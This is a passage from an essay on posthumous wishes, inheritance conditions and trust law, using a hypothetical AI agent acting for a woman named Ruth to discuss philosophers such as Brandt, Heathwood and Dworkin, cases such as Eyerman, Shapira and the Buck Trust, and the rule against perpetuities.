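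Such a system could increase Ruth's control, because a written condition leaves gaps. If her will says that her grandson must live in the house, he might keep a bedroom there and spend his weekdays in another city, and a sympathetic trustee might let him. An agent trained on Ruth's messages could conclude that she would have objected and stop the money. If she had given it enough discretion, it could even set new conditions when he married or changed jobs.

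However, the same ability would weaken one of the older complaints, that the uses the dead chose for their money become obsolete. The founder of a leper hospital could not learn that leprosy had disappeared, but an agent could notice and move the money to something else the founder would have supported. Living people would have no more say than before. Hirsch and Wang had little concern about flexible trusts because a living trustee would make the decisions. An agent that imitates Ruth may be just as flexible, but her grandson could persuade it only of what it predicted Ruth would have accepted.

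Catanzaro's remedy would do little for the grandson. The rule against perpetuities limits how far in the future interests in property can become certain. His allowance starts at Ruth's death and ends, at the latest, at his own, so even a strict version of the rule would probably allow the condition. The rule would be more useful against an agent that tried to direct his grandchildren. To protect the grandson, lawmakers would have to restrict the kinds of conditions a testator can impose or the discretion an agent has in applying them.

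The danger of a society ruled by the dead is also much more speculative than the danger to one family, because it would arise only if a great many wealthy people appointed such agents and generations of legislators left them in place.

### What the living would lose by refusing

Many old endowments still do good, and ending them all after 19 years would be wasteful. Turgot could answer that living people are free to continue a foundation because it is useful, without giving its founder any authority. But it matters whether people must act to end a foundation or to keep it. Jefferson preferred laws that expire to laws that someone must repeal, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent repeal. The same obstacles can prevent people from renewing something good. A scholarship that needed fresh approval every year could not safely promise a student three years of fees, and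 Turgot's subscribers might lose interest in a cause while people still needed help.

Refusing to obey the dead also makes it harder for living people to plan, as the reliance argument implies. This is a strong objection to an agent that accepts Ruth's instructions and later decides for itself that the living have better uses for her money, but a much weaker one to limits she knows about in advance. If she knew that the law or the agent's operator would allow the scholarship's terms to be revised after fifty years, she could decide whether to give the money on that basis. It is therefore better to set limits before anyone relies on the instruction than to leave them to the agent's judgment after her death.

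A defender of the condition can say that the grandson is free to refuse the money, and that he would be no better off if Ruth had left him nothing. That is true on the day she dies but less convincing ten years later, if he has come to depend on the allowance and can keep it only by turning down work elsewhere. If Ruth were still alive, she might see that the condition no longer made sense. Her agent could at least have asked, while she was alive, whether she wanted it to continue in those circumstances.

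Hardly any of this counts against burning the diaries. It takes an afternoon, ties up no money and does not require anyone to live differently. The main risk is that the diaries contain something a living person needs, such as a record of an inherited illness. Later generations could revise a scholarship but could not recover burned diaries, so it would be sensible for the agent to ask Ruth about this risk too before she dies.

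## Which wishes count once a person can no longer change their mind

Suppose Ruth told an agent at 40 to burn her diaries after her death, never mentioned it again, and died at 90. She had fifty years to cancel the instruction and can no longer do so. She also no longer wants the diaries burned, because the dead do not want anything. When living people stop wanting something, we normally stop trying to get it for them. Anyone who thinks burning the diaries is good for Ruth has to explain why her wish is different.

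### The boy who wanted a roller-coaster ride

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised the problem in 1979 with the example of his son, who decides at six that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Brandt thought someone planning for the son's lifetime well-being could more or less ignore this wish, and he observed that "we pay no attention to our own past desires".

Brandt was not thinking about death, but Heathwood points out that people's desires about what happens after their death are always gone by the time they can be fulfilled. Defenders of the desire-frustration account, on which later events harm people by going against what they wanted, therefore need a reason to dismiss the boy's wish that doesn't also dismiss Ruth's. Heathwood tests four ways of handling the boy's wish.

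The simplest view is concurrentism, which counts only the desires a person still has. On this view, a fifty-year-old who has lost interest in roller coasters loses nothing by not riding them, but Ruth's wish about her diaries also stops counting once she dies. Concurrentism has odd results before death too. If Ruth develops dementia at 85 and forgets that she has a brother, the payments to him stop being good for her, although she never decided against them.

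Another answer is that many desires are conditional on the person still having them later. People who want to go for a walk this evening usually want to go only if they still feel like it then. If they don't, the desire lapses and staying at home does them no harm. The boy's wish was probably conditional in this way. Wishes about what happens after death are different, since nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it once they are dead.

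This works less well if the boy had insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty. The desire-frustration account then implies that missing it is bad for him to some extent, even if his present dislike of roller coasters makes it better for him overall not to ride. Heathwood finds it implausible that missing the ride is bad for him at all. Adults also have unconditional wishes, some of them much more serious. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) gives the example of a Buddhist who wants to remain one in old age, whether or not the wish lasts. Even someone with that wish might later convert to Christianity.

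A defender of posthumous harm can instead argue that Ruth's wish still counts because it ended only with her death, whereas the son's doesn't because he changed his mind. Heathwood tests this by supposing that the son lost his wish because he hit his head. On the defender's view, the wish should still count because he never changed his mind, but it seems right to ignore it on his fiftieth birthday all the same.

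That example is less decisive than it looks, because it is unusual in two other ways. A six-year-old has little idea what he will like at fifty, and the point of riding a roller coaster is to enjoy it. Suppose instead that a woman of 49 has arranged to give her family's letters to a museum on her next birthday, and a head injury then leaves her unable to understand the plan. It is much less obvious that her wish no longer matters. The boy's wish may lapse because of what he wanted rather than how he stopped wanting it.

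The remaining answer is that missing the ride does harm the son, but the harm is in the past, so he can ignore it. Heathwood supports this with a case of Parfit's. A patient learns that either he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have an equally painful one-hour operation tomorrow, and that he will remember neither. It seems he should hope he had the ten-hour one, although it involved far more pain. If past harms have no bearing on what we should do now, the fifty-year-old can agree that his six-year-old self was worse off and still skip the ride.

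This answer could also let the agent ignore Ruth's wish, because most defenders of posthumous harm think that if the agent keeps the diaries, the harm to Ruth falls in her lifetime, while she had the wish. Events after death could then still harm people, but those harms would give nobody a reason to act. Heathwood mentions some ways to avoid this result. Other people might have reason to care about a person's past harms even if that person does not. It may be reasonable to discount past pain but not past failures, and past harms may matter less than future ones but still matter. Any of these would allow Ruth's wish to count again, but the boy's might then count too.

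### What a change of mind does to a wish

Boonin accepts that some abandoned wishes still count. In one of his examples, Chris wants for years to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but his tastes start to change a week before, and on the day he wants easy listening, which his friends play. If he wanted rock only on the condition that he would still want it on the day, the old wish has lapsed. Otherwise, Boonin says, his friends harm him in one sense, because he gets less of what he wants over his whole life, and benefit him in another, because he gets more of what he wants from that day on. Boonin thinks the claim that they harm him sounds absurd only because we take it to mean that the rest of his life will go worse.

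Asker argues that people may instead reject the result because they think that thwarting Chris's old wish does not harm him at all, since he changed his mind. Boonin's distinction does not answer them, because he still says that thwarting the wish makes Chris's life as a whole worse.

In Asker's example, Andy wants exactly one poem read at his eightieth birthday party. He chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he replaces it with her *On Aging*. Neither wish is conditional on his continuing to hold it. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have wishes about anything as complex as poetry, and his family reads *On Aging*. Surely they had more reason to read the poem he settled on. If both wishes counted equally, they would have had no more reason to read it than the other, because the harm of thwarting one wish would cancel the benefit of fulfilling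 the other.

Boonin's distinction does not help here. Andy has no wishes about poetry for the rest of his life, so both effects concern only his life as a whole. Asker describes a parallel case in which Alex chooses a poem for his funeral, changes his mind and dies. Alex's family has no remaining life of his to consider, and the same is true of any agent acting for a dead principal.

Asker prefers a principle, also defended by Luper, that adds a condition to the desire-frustration account. Under this principle, thwarting a wish harms people if they do not give it up before the time it concerns. Dying or having a stroke does not count as giving up a wish. Andy's and Alex's final choices therefore matter, and the principle does not imply that ignoring their earlier choices harms them.

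Douglas Portmore objects that this can make a person's good depend on luck. If Alex kept switching between the poems, whichever he happened to favour when he died would count. Portmore also thinks it implausible that a wish someone held and worked towards for many years should stop counting because of a sudden infatuation with something else. Asker answers that the principle identifies some cases of harm without ruling out others, and that we could also require the wish to be long-standing and stable. This is enough for Asker's purpose of showing that some events after death harm people, but an agent needs more, because it still has to read one of the poems even if Alex never had a stable preference.

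Boonin rejected a principle like Asker's as ad hoc, because he saw no reason why giving up a desire should affect well-being differently from losing it involuntarily. Asker replies with comparisons to promises and wills. If you promise to display an artist's work no matter what, and the artist later tells you not to bother, the promise no longer binds you. When parents sign a new will, it replaces the old one, however firmly they meant the old one at the time.

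In both comparisons, people make their change of mind known. Suppose Ruth stopped caring about the diaries at 60 but never told the agent. After her death, it finds a letter telling a friend she hopes her granddaughter will read them. If abandoned wishes do not count, burning the diaries no longer benefits Ruth, and her later hope counts in favour of keeping them. But she never released the agent from its promise. Someone who bases the agent's duty on that promise has to decide whether a letter to a friend can release the agent. A sceptic about posthumous harm would say that neither burning nor keeping the diaries can benefit Ruth, and would look to the granddaughter's interests instead.

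Some people try to stop themselves from changing their minds. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes his wife promise not to let him keep it. By the time he inherits it, he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him keep the land. She seems to have reason to refuse. Asker thinks this is because it would be better for the poor to have the land, not because she promised. If he had first made her promise to stop him from giving the land away, and had later become generous, the case for stopping him would seem much weaker. An agent should likewise be wary of an instruction to ignore whatever its principal says later, at least while the principal is still competent.

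### When the principal is alive but has lost capacity

Ruth could also lose the ability to change her mind while she is alive. Doctors face this problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies with her intellect and does not want anyone to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect but enjoys gardening and music.

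The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that respecting the autonomy of a person with dementia requires following the directive she made while competent. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why we let people make choices that seem bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. This gives little support to directives, since people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin preferred the answer that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. On this view, people should also be able to decide how their lives will go after they become incompetent.

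Dworkin illustrated this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, doctors should give him the blood, because he is making a new decision about his own life. But suppose the accident that made the transfusion necessary also left him temporarily deranged, and he would be appalled to learn later that he had received it. Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would then violate his autonomy because, although he still wants it, he has lost the capacity to overrule his earlier decision.

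Dworkin accepted that the right to autonomy of people with dementia requires others to deny them treatment they refused in advance, even if they now plead for it. He allowed that we might have other good reasons to give in, or might be unable to refuse, but thought that giving in would still violate their autonomy. In his view, this applies only if they did not change their minds while competent and if they actually made a decision with circumstances like the present ones in view. It is not enough that refusing treatment would fit their character.

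Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in what we value coming about. There is no point in giving an adult the dolls she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. This distinction explains Brandt's example better than Heathwood's four answers do. The boy wanted an experience that he can no longer enjoy, so it does not matter whether he lost the wish by growing up or by hitting his head. Ruth's wish for privacy is more like the sailor's wish for his boat.

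The law professor Rebecca Dresser has opposed Dworkin's position since 1986. She argued early on that decisions about care can affect only a patient's present and future, so trying to satisfy past interests is useless. Dworkin can answer this with the example of the sailor's boat. Dresser also suggested that dementia may change people so much that the patient is no longer the person who wrote the directive. Dworkin disagreed, but he admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if she were right.

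Dresser has a stronger argument about how well people understand what they are deciding. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she cites research showing that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Many patients adapt, so a directive may shorten a life that the patient is enjoying. She had told the President's Council on Bioethics, in *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), that people often don't notice that their preferences have changed, so they leave old directives in place. She also recalled a study in which dialysis patients completed directives about advanced Alzheimer's disease. Only a third wanted others to follow the directives strictly, while another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway and the rest wanted them to ignore the directives completely.

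Dresser and Dworkin both wrote about Margo, a woman with fairly advanced Alzheimer's who seemed to enjoy her life. Dresser would ask how each treatment would affect Margo now. Antibiotics for pneumonia would probably work and burden her little, whereas chemotherapy might make her suffer for a chance of living another year. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

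Some philosophers take positions between these two. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that a patient's present interests should decide as long as she still values things, such as her family, even if she needs help to act on those values. Dees imagines Marvin, who writes a directive refusing treatment once he can no longer recognize his family, but who is content watching game shows when that time comes. Dees would presume that the directive should be followed, because people have an important interest in the shape of their lives as a whole, but he does not think this interest is automatically decisive.

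The dispute also covers money. Dworkin mentions a person who directs that his property should go to charity instead of paying for his care. Suppose Ruth, at 40, told the agent to keep paying her brother whatever happened to her, and at 88 she has dementia and needs the money for a nurse. On Dworkin's view, if she had considered that she might need the money herself, her autonomy would require the agent to keep paying her brother. By Dresser's reasoning, the agent should pay for the nurse. If Ruth had not considered that possibility, even Dworkin's argument would not support leaving her without care.

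After Ruth dies, following an old instruction can't make her suffer, so Dresser's strongest objection no longer applies. But Dresser's doubts about whether people understand their instructions and keep them up to date still do.

### An instruction fifty years old

These arguments suggest that the agent finding Ruth's instruction about the diaries should ask whether she meant it to hold even if conditions changed, whether she reaffirmed it, and whether she knew enough when she gave it.

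Ruth's wish did not depend on her still having it after death, but it may have depended on other facts, such as her husband being alive. Suppose that at 40 she was writing about an unhappy marriage and wanted to spare his feelings. If he died when she was 70, that reason for burning the diaries may no longer apply. If she thought that nobody should ever read them, his death makes no difference. The agent also has to decide whether the instruction covers the volumes she wrote later. It probably does if she told the agent to burn "my diaries" and expected to keep writing.

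She never reaffirmed the instruction in words. Her silence might mean she was satisfied with it, but after fifty years she might well have forgotten it. Her conduct may be better evidence. If she went on writing candidly and kept every volume locked away, she was probably relying on the agent to burn them. If she started lending volumes to her granddaughter at 75, she had probably changed her mind, even though she never cancelled the instruction.

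At 40, Ruth knew what was in the diaries and what burning them would mean, so she was better informed than most people who write directives about dementia. She didn't know what would happen later, but that matters only if it affects her reason for wanting them burned. Suppose she became a famous novelist at 60. Readers would then lose more if the agent burned the diaries, but if she wanted them burned for privacy, her fame would strengthen that reason.

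If Ruth wanted privacy and kept the diaries locked away, the agent should burn them even though the instruction is old. By the same tests, the case for following her instructions is much weaker for a scholarship she set up at 40 for students learning shorthand. She could not have known how few employers would want shorthand by the time she died. Her wish to help students may have lasted, but the agent has little reason to think she would have insisted on the course. The case is weaker still for the condition on her grandson's allowance if she wrote it before he was born, because she could not have considered what it would mean for him.

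The agent could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking Ruth while she is still competent. It should ask at regular intervals and explain what has changed, since she might otherwise confirm an old instruction without thinking. She should also say in advance what the agent should do if she does not reply. The payments to her brother need more care, because she asked never to hear about them. The agent could ask every five years whether she wants them to continue. As long as it always asks on schedule and in the same words, she can't infer from the question whether her brother has received the money.

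## Which instructions courts refuse or rewrite

If Ruth's grandson moves out of the family house and the agent stops his allowance, he can ask a court to set the condition aside. In the United States and England, people may generally leave their property as they like, and anyone who objects must show that the case falls under one of a few exceptions. The judge will start with those exceptions, not with whether Ruth still has interests or whether the agent made her a promise.

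Sitkoff (2018) writes in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law* that American law gives people more control over their property after death than any other modern legal system. Property owners can leave their relatives nothing, or attach conditions that continue after their death. The law protects spouses and creditors, taxes some transfers and limits how far ahead people can tie up property. Otherwise, judges mostly try to work out what the dead person wanted and carry it out. Because the right belongs to the giver, Ruth's grandson can only hope to inherit while she is alive, and she can disinherit him whenever she likes.

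Civil-law countries usually protect children as well. In France, parents must leave a fixed share of their estate to their children and can leave the rest as they wish. England has no fixed shares, but its courts can award money to close relatives and dependants if a will does not make reasonable provision for them. Under rules like France's, Ruth's grandson might inherit part of her estate in place of a dead parent, wherever he lived. She could still attach her condition to anything she gave him beyond that.

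### An order to destroy a house

Louise Woodruff Johnston died in January 1973. In her will, she told her executor to demolish her house at 4 Kingsbury Place in St. Louis, sell the land and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. She gave no reason. Her neighbours sued to save the house and lost at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled for them, two to one, in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975).

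The house and land were worth $40,000. The empty lot would sell for at most $5,000, leaving the estate no more than $650 after paying $4,350 for demolition. Neighbouring property would also lose an estimated $10,000 in value. The majority held that this much waste, with no benefit to anyone, was contrary to public policy. It accepted that Johnston could have demolished the house herself, but observed that living owners, unlike testators, would bear the loss and so seldom destroy their own property.

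The majority found support in older cases about useless instructions. In 1882 a judge refused to let an English testator's trustees brick up a house and leave it empty for twenty years, as she had ordered. In 1915 Scottish judges rejected a woman's bequest for eleven statues of her family, to stand inside a tower that the public could not enter.

Judge Clemens dissented, complaining that his colleagues had called Johnston's wish senseless without knowing her reasons. The heirs who stood to gain from saving the house had not objected to its demolition. The street already had one vacant lot, which the residents' trustees looked after well. The city had declared the street a landmark only after Johnston died and her neighbours applied.

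The majority said the demolition was "without benefit to the dead woman" but gave no argument for this. A sceptic about posthumous harm would agree with the claim. Someone who disagrees could still accept the result, since the losses to living people were large and nobody knew how much the demolition mattered to Johnston. Clemens's complaint is harder to answer. Johnston may have hated the thought of strangers living in her home, a reason much like Ruth's for burning her diaries.

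The diaries are an easier case than the house because they are probably worth little and burning them harms no neighbours. If they became valuable, her heirs might argue that burning them would be waste, so stating her reason in the instructions would help. But the heirs could go to court only if they learned of the instruction in time. Johnston's neighbours had time to sue, but an agent could have the diaries burned before anyone knew about them.

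### Conditions on marriage and conduct

David Shapira, an Ohio doctor, died in 1973 and left most of his estate in equal shares to his three children. His son Daniel, who was 21, would receive his share only if he was married to a Jewish woman whose parents were both Jewish, or married one within seven years. Otherwise his share would go to the State of Israel. Daniel asked an Ohio court to remove the condition, and in *Shapira v. Union National Bank* (1974) the judge refused.

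Daniel argued that a court would violate his constitutional right to marry if it enforced his father's condition. He relied on *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a 1948 Supreme Court decision that prevented state courts from enforcing private agreements that barred Black people from living in certain houses. The judge answered that nobody was asking the court to stop Daniel from marrying anyone, and that his father was free to attach a condition to the inheritance because he could have left him nothing.

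However, the judge accepted that some conditions are invalid. A testator cannot penalize someone for marrying, at least if it is a first marriage, or pay someone to get divorced. A partial restriction on marriage must be reasonable. In 1854, a Virginia court had rejected a condition that a woman remain a Quaker, because only five or six unmarried Quaker men lived near her and she would lose her membership if she married anyone else. The Ohio judge thought that Daniel had a much wider choice, since he could travel by plane and freeway, and that seven years gave him enough time. The gift to Israel also mattered, because it showed that Dr Shapira wanted to preserve the Jewish faith and was not merely punishing his son.

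Judges still disagree about clauses that make an inheritance depend on whom the heir marries. In *In Re Estate of Feinberg* (2008), the Appellate Court of Illinois refused to enforce a provision that treated grandchildren as dead if they married outside the Jewish faith and their spouse did not convert within a year. The Illinois Supreme Court later upheld the provision. *The Jewish Clause*, an article about the earlier ruling, describes a stricter test in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law. Under that test, a condition is invalid if it encourages the disruption of a family relationship or seriously interferes with someone's freedom to marry or divorce.

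An American court would probably enforce Ruth's condition while her grandson is single, because it concerns only where he lives and he can refuse the money. He would have a stronger case against it if he married someone who could not live in the house, perhaps because her work was elsewhere. He would then have to choose between the allowance and living with his wife, and he could argue that the condition encouraged them to separate.

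He might also object that the condition is vague. The Ohio judge noted that English courts had struck down several marriage conditions because their wording was too uncertain. "Lives in the family house" is also uncertain. An agent could predict what Ruth would have said, but that would not help him much unless he knew the prediction before he arranged his life around the condition.

### Unlawful purposes

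The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that most American states have adopted in some form, requires a trust's purposes to be lawful, possible to achieve and not contrary to public policy. The trust and its terms must also be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. A settlor therefore cannot require the trustee to commit a crime and cannot use a trust to cheat creditors. Ruth could not, for example, have the agent pay her brother as a way of hiding money from her creditors.

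Public policy also limits whom a scholarship can exclude. In 1957 the US Supreme Court held that a Philadelphia college, founded under a will for poor white male orphans, could not turn away Black applicants because the board running it was an agency of the state. In 1966 the Court reached a similar decision about a whites-only park in Macon, Georgia, even though the city had handed control to private trustees. Both rulings depended on the institutions' public character, but the code's official commentary also treats private charitable trusts as contrary to public policy if they involve invidious discrimination.

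When a court refuses an instruction, the rest of the gift often still takes effect. Johnston's executor could still sell her property and add the proceeds to her estate, as she had wanted, without demolishing the house first. If Ruth reserved her scholarship for white students, a court could remove the restriction and keep the scholarship.

### Pulitzer's newspapers

Courts can also change lawful terms if events that the settlor did not foresee would otherwise defeat the trust's purpose, a power called equitable deviation. A well-known example is the trust of Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911. He left most of the shares in the company that published the New York *World* in trust for his family and forbade the trustees to sell them "under any circumstances whatever". He also told his sons to preserve and perpetuate the paper, to which he said he had sacrificed his health.

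By 1931 the sons, who were the trustees, wanted the company to sell the *World* and its two sister papers. The three papers had together lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926, and nearly $2 million in 1930 alone. The company's reserves would last no more than three months. Surrogate Foley, the judge in charge of the estate, authorized the trustees to go ahead (*In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, Surrogate's Court, 1931).

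Foley reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to give his children a fair income and leave the capital intact for his grandchildren. He thought such a sensible businessman could not have wanted, out of vanity, to keep the papers going until they had used up the whole trust.

Pulitzer's own words make this doubtful. He had written that he conducted the *World* "from motives higher than mere gain", and he allowed the trustees to sell his shares in a St. Louis paper but not these. A better argument for the sale is that the ban could no longer achieve what he wanted, since the company would soon have run out of money to publish the papers.

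But that argument would also have given the trustees a reason to look for a buyer who would keep the *World* going. A group of the paper's veteran employees had made an offer, but Foley said he had no power to choose between bids or approve a particular contract, and left the decision to the company's directors. An agent that had to sell something Ruth wanted it to keep could do more for her by considering her reasons when choosing a buyer.

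New York courts still use this power. In *Matter of Smathers* (2008), a bank asked to sell a building on Fifth Avenue despite a ban in the owner's will. The decision cites the Pulitzer decision and says any change must accomplish what the testator intended.

### The Buck Trust

Courts can rewrite the terms of a charitable gift under a power called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". *Beyond Donor Intent*, a paper on burdensome charitable gifts, explains that English judges developed this power to deal with restrictions that had become inefficient. Under the traditional test, the original purpose must have become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and the donor must have had a more general wish to support charity.

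The best-known modern dispute about cy-près concerned Beryl Buck, a widow who died in 1975 in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. She left money to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) put the gift at $7.6 million. Most of it was oil company stock, and when Shell bought the stock in 1979, the trust's holdings were worth about $253 million. Marin was then one of the richest counties in the United States.

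The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served four other counties as well. According to its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, it was soon giving far more to Marin than to the other four combined. The foundation's rules allowed it to vary the terms of gifts without going to court, but only by unanimous vote. In January 1984 its committee split four to two, with one abstention. The foundation therefore asked a court to let it spend some of the money in the other counties, arguing that the trust's growth and Marin's wealth had made the restriction impracticable and inefficient.

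*The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) argues that the foundation could not win without a change in the law. The foundation did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs, and its own director had written in 1983 that good applications from the county asked for more than the trust could pay. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence that other counties had comparable needs, so the foundation concentrated on showing that its spending in Marin was inefficient. To do this, it criticized grants it had previously praised, which infuriated the charities that had received them.

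After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned its role. Some other parties still sought cy-près, but Thompson refused it on 15 August 1986. He found that Buck had wanted the money spent in Marin no matter how much it was worth. Nobody appealed. The case cost the trust more than $12 million in legal fees. A new foundation took over, and the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that it has since given away over $1 billion from the trust within the county. The trust is still worth over $1 billion.

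The strongest argument for the San Francisco Foundation was about what Buck would have wanted. John Simon, a Yale professor who had advised it, described her situation as "posthumous surprise". She thought she was making a gift of a reasonable size for one county, and she might have wanted to share such an unexpected fortune with the neighbouring ones. But all five of her wills contained the Marin restriction, and her lawyer said she had believed the stock was worth much more than its market price. Still, she is unlikely to have expected Shell to pay more than twenty times the value used for her estate's taxes.

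Dale also points out that the will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin but did not limit the benefits to its residents. They could have paid for medical research there that helped people everywhere. Trustees who find a restriction too narrow should read it carefully before asking a court to remove it.

Under the reasoning in the Buck case, a court could not apply cy-près to Ruth's scholarship just because the money could do more for students elsewhere. It would need a more serious reason, such as the closure of the only college the scholarship could support. It could then choose a similar college.

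### Protecting the living or the settlor's purpose

In all these cases except Johnston's, the judges said they were respecting what the dead person wanted. They also had living people to consider. Daniel Shapira would have been better off without his father's condition, and poorer counties would have gained from a different decision about the Buck Trust, but both judges followed the donor's wishes.

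One explanation is that living people stood to benefit from those instructions. Israel would receive Daniel's share if Daniel did not meet the condition, and people in Marin received the grants, but nobody would have gained from demolishing Johnston's house. This suggests that judges are more likely to intervene when an instruction does living people no good, or is about to destroy property they depend on, and that judges seldom ask whether an instruction does as much good as possible.

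The Uniform Trust Code gives courts several powers to change a trust:

| Type of trust | When a court may act | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Private | All the beneficiaries agree, and the change is consistent with the settlor's material purposes | Change or end the trust |
| Private or charitable | Circumstances the settlor did not anticipate have arisen, and a change will further the trust's purposes | Change its terms or end it |
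| Private or charitable | The existing terms on administration are impracticable or wasteful | Change those terms |
| Charitable | The purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | Redirect the property to similar purposes |

A settlor cannot remove these powers by writing that nobody may ever change the trust. Newman (2005), in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*, lists fourteen rules that apply whatever the settlor says. John Langbein, who helped draft the code, thinks some of these rules, including the one that protects these powers, override settlors' intentions, while others help fulfil them. One of the latter requires trustees to act in good faith, which most settlors would want anyway.

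"Wasteful" is an addition to the traditional test for cy-près that states such as Utah have adopted by statute (Utah Code, 2026). It might have given the San Francisco Foundation a better argument, but probably not a winning one. Paying for useful projects in a rich county is not obviously wasteful just because a poorer county would have gained more.

English law gives living people more control than American law does in both kinds of trust. The beneficiaries of a private trust can end it early if they are all adults, have mental capacity and agree. Newman quotes two American scholars who say that in England the dead hand rules only "by the sufferance of the beneficiaries". Since *Claflin v. Claflin*, a Massachusetts case from 1889, American courts have not let beneficiaries end a trust early if doing so would defeat one of the settlor's material purposes.

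Suppose Ruth's trust pays her grandson while he lives in the house and gives whatever is left to her niece when he leaves or dies. In England, the grandson and niece could agree to divide the fund, and he could then live anywhere. An American judge would probably refuse to allow the division, because keeping him in the house seems to be one of Ruth's main purposes.

The Charities Act 1960 allowed English courts to redirect a charitable gift once its original purpose was no longer a suitable and effective way of using the money, in light of the spirit of the gift. An English judge would therefore find it easier to change Ruth's scholarship. In 1987 Dale knew of no data on whether powers like this discourage giving, but suggested checking whether donations in Britain had fallen after the Act.

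### Why detailed instructions fail sooner

The law professors Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord argue that settlors who try to control more tend to achieve less, which they call the dead-hand paradox. David Horton describes their argument in a review for Jotwell, *Trust Alteration in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). The more specific a restriction is, the more likely it is to become harmful or impossible to follow when circumstances change. For example, a trust that must pay someone a regular income could disqualify that person from public health insurance during an expensive illness. A trustee with more discretion could hold the money back.

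Pennell and Weisbord think that restrictions last longer if courts or trustees can alter them. Some states now let trustees decant a trust, which means moving its property into a new trust with different terms, without asking a court. Pennell and Weisbord also warn that this flexibility can help rich families protect their wealth from taxes for generations.

The paradox fits Pulitzer's absolute ban, which lasted only twenty years after his death. It fits Buck's restriction less well, because that has survived for half a century even though it names a single county. The difference may be that Buck specified the place but not what the money should pay for. Marin will probably always have some charitable needs, whereas a newspaper can lose its readers. Settlors who want a restriction to last should therefore consider how easily events could make it unworkable, as well as how detailed it is.

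A scholarship for "students in my home county" could continue for a very long time, but one for shorthand students at a named college depends on the survival of both the course and the college. Ruth could make the shorthand scholarship more durable by saying that she wants to help local people train for office work and that shorthand is only her first choice. She could also let the agent change the course without going to court, because a court case might use up much of a small fund. She would need to understand that power when she agreed to it. Buck's lawyer testified that he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation if he had known about its power to vary gifts.

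The grandson's allowance is more difficult because Ruth's purpose is unclear. If the house burned down, a court could find that she mainly wanted to support him and let the payments continue. But if he moved away for a better job, the agent could argue that young people often do this and that Ruth probably added the condition to discourage it. A court would then have little reason to depart from her terms, because she had anticipated the change. The outcome could depend on whether she had ever told the agent which mattered more to her, his welfare or keeping someone from the family in the house.

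## How long instructions may bind

Courts usually rewrite an instruction only after something has gone wrong with it, whereas a time limit stops an instruction from binding people after a certain point even if it is still working well. The rule against perpetuities was for centuries the main time limit in English and American law. Most American states have abolished the rule or weakened it so much that a private trust can last for hundreds of years.

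### Applying the rule

English judges began to develop the rule against perpetuities in the Duke of Norfolk's Case in 1682. John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, later condensed it into a single sentence. In plainer words, a future right to property is valid only if it must vest, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the right was created.

A right vests when we know who holds it and no condition remains to be met. The person whose death starts the 21 years is called a life in being. Twenty-one was then the age of majority, so the period roughly covered the lifetimes of people the owner could have known and the childhood of the next generation.

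To apply the rule to a gift in a will:

1. Start from the date of the testator's death, when the gift takes effect.
2. Ask what still has to happen before we know who will get the property.
3. Look for someone alive on that date for whom the following is true: within 21 years of their death, the event must either have happened or have become impossible.
4. If there is such a person, the gift is valid. If there is not, the traditional rule makes it void from the start.

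Suppose Ruth leaves money to "the first of my grandson's children to reach 21", and he has no children yet. Any child of his must be born during his life or within about nine months of his death. Within 21 years of his death, plus the extra time the rule allows for pregnancy, either one of them will have reached 21 or none ever will, so the gift is valid.

If she instead leaves the money to the first of his children to graduate from college, the gift fails. He might have a child after Ruth's death who graduates at 30, more than 21 years after everyone alive at Ruth's death has died. This is extremely unlikely, but under the traditional rule the mere possibility voids the gift. *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (Waggoner, 2014) describes some notorious results of this rule. Judges struck down gifts because an elderly woman might have another baby, or because a man might marry someone who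 had not yet been born.

The rule limits how long ownership can remain uncertain, not how long a trust can last. Suppose Ruth's trust pays an income to her grandson for life, then to his children for their lives, and finally gives the capital to her niece Clara or Clara's heirs. Clara's right vests on the day Ruth dies, because she only has to wait for it. The children's rights vest by the time their father dies. All these rights vest soon enough to satisfy the rule, but a child born after Ruth's death might live to 100, and the trust would continue until then.

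Even so, the rule kept most family trusts fairly short. Once everyone with a claim has been identified, they can often agree to end the trust. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, puts the practical limit at roughly 100 years.

### Disney and the descendants of King Charles III

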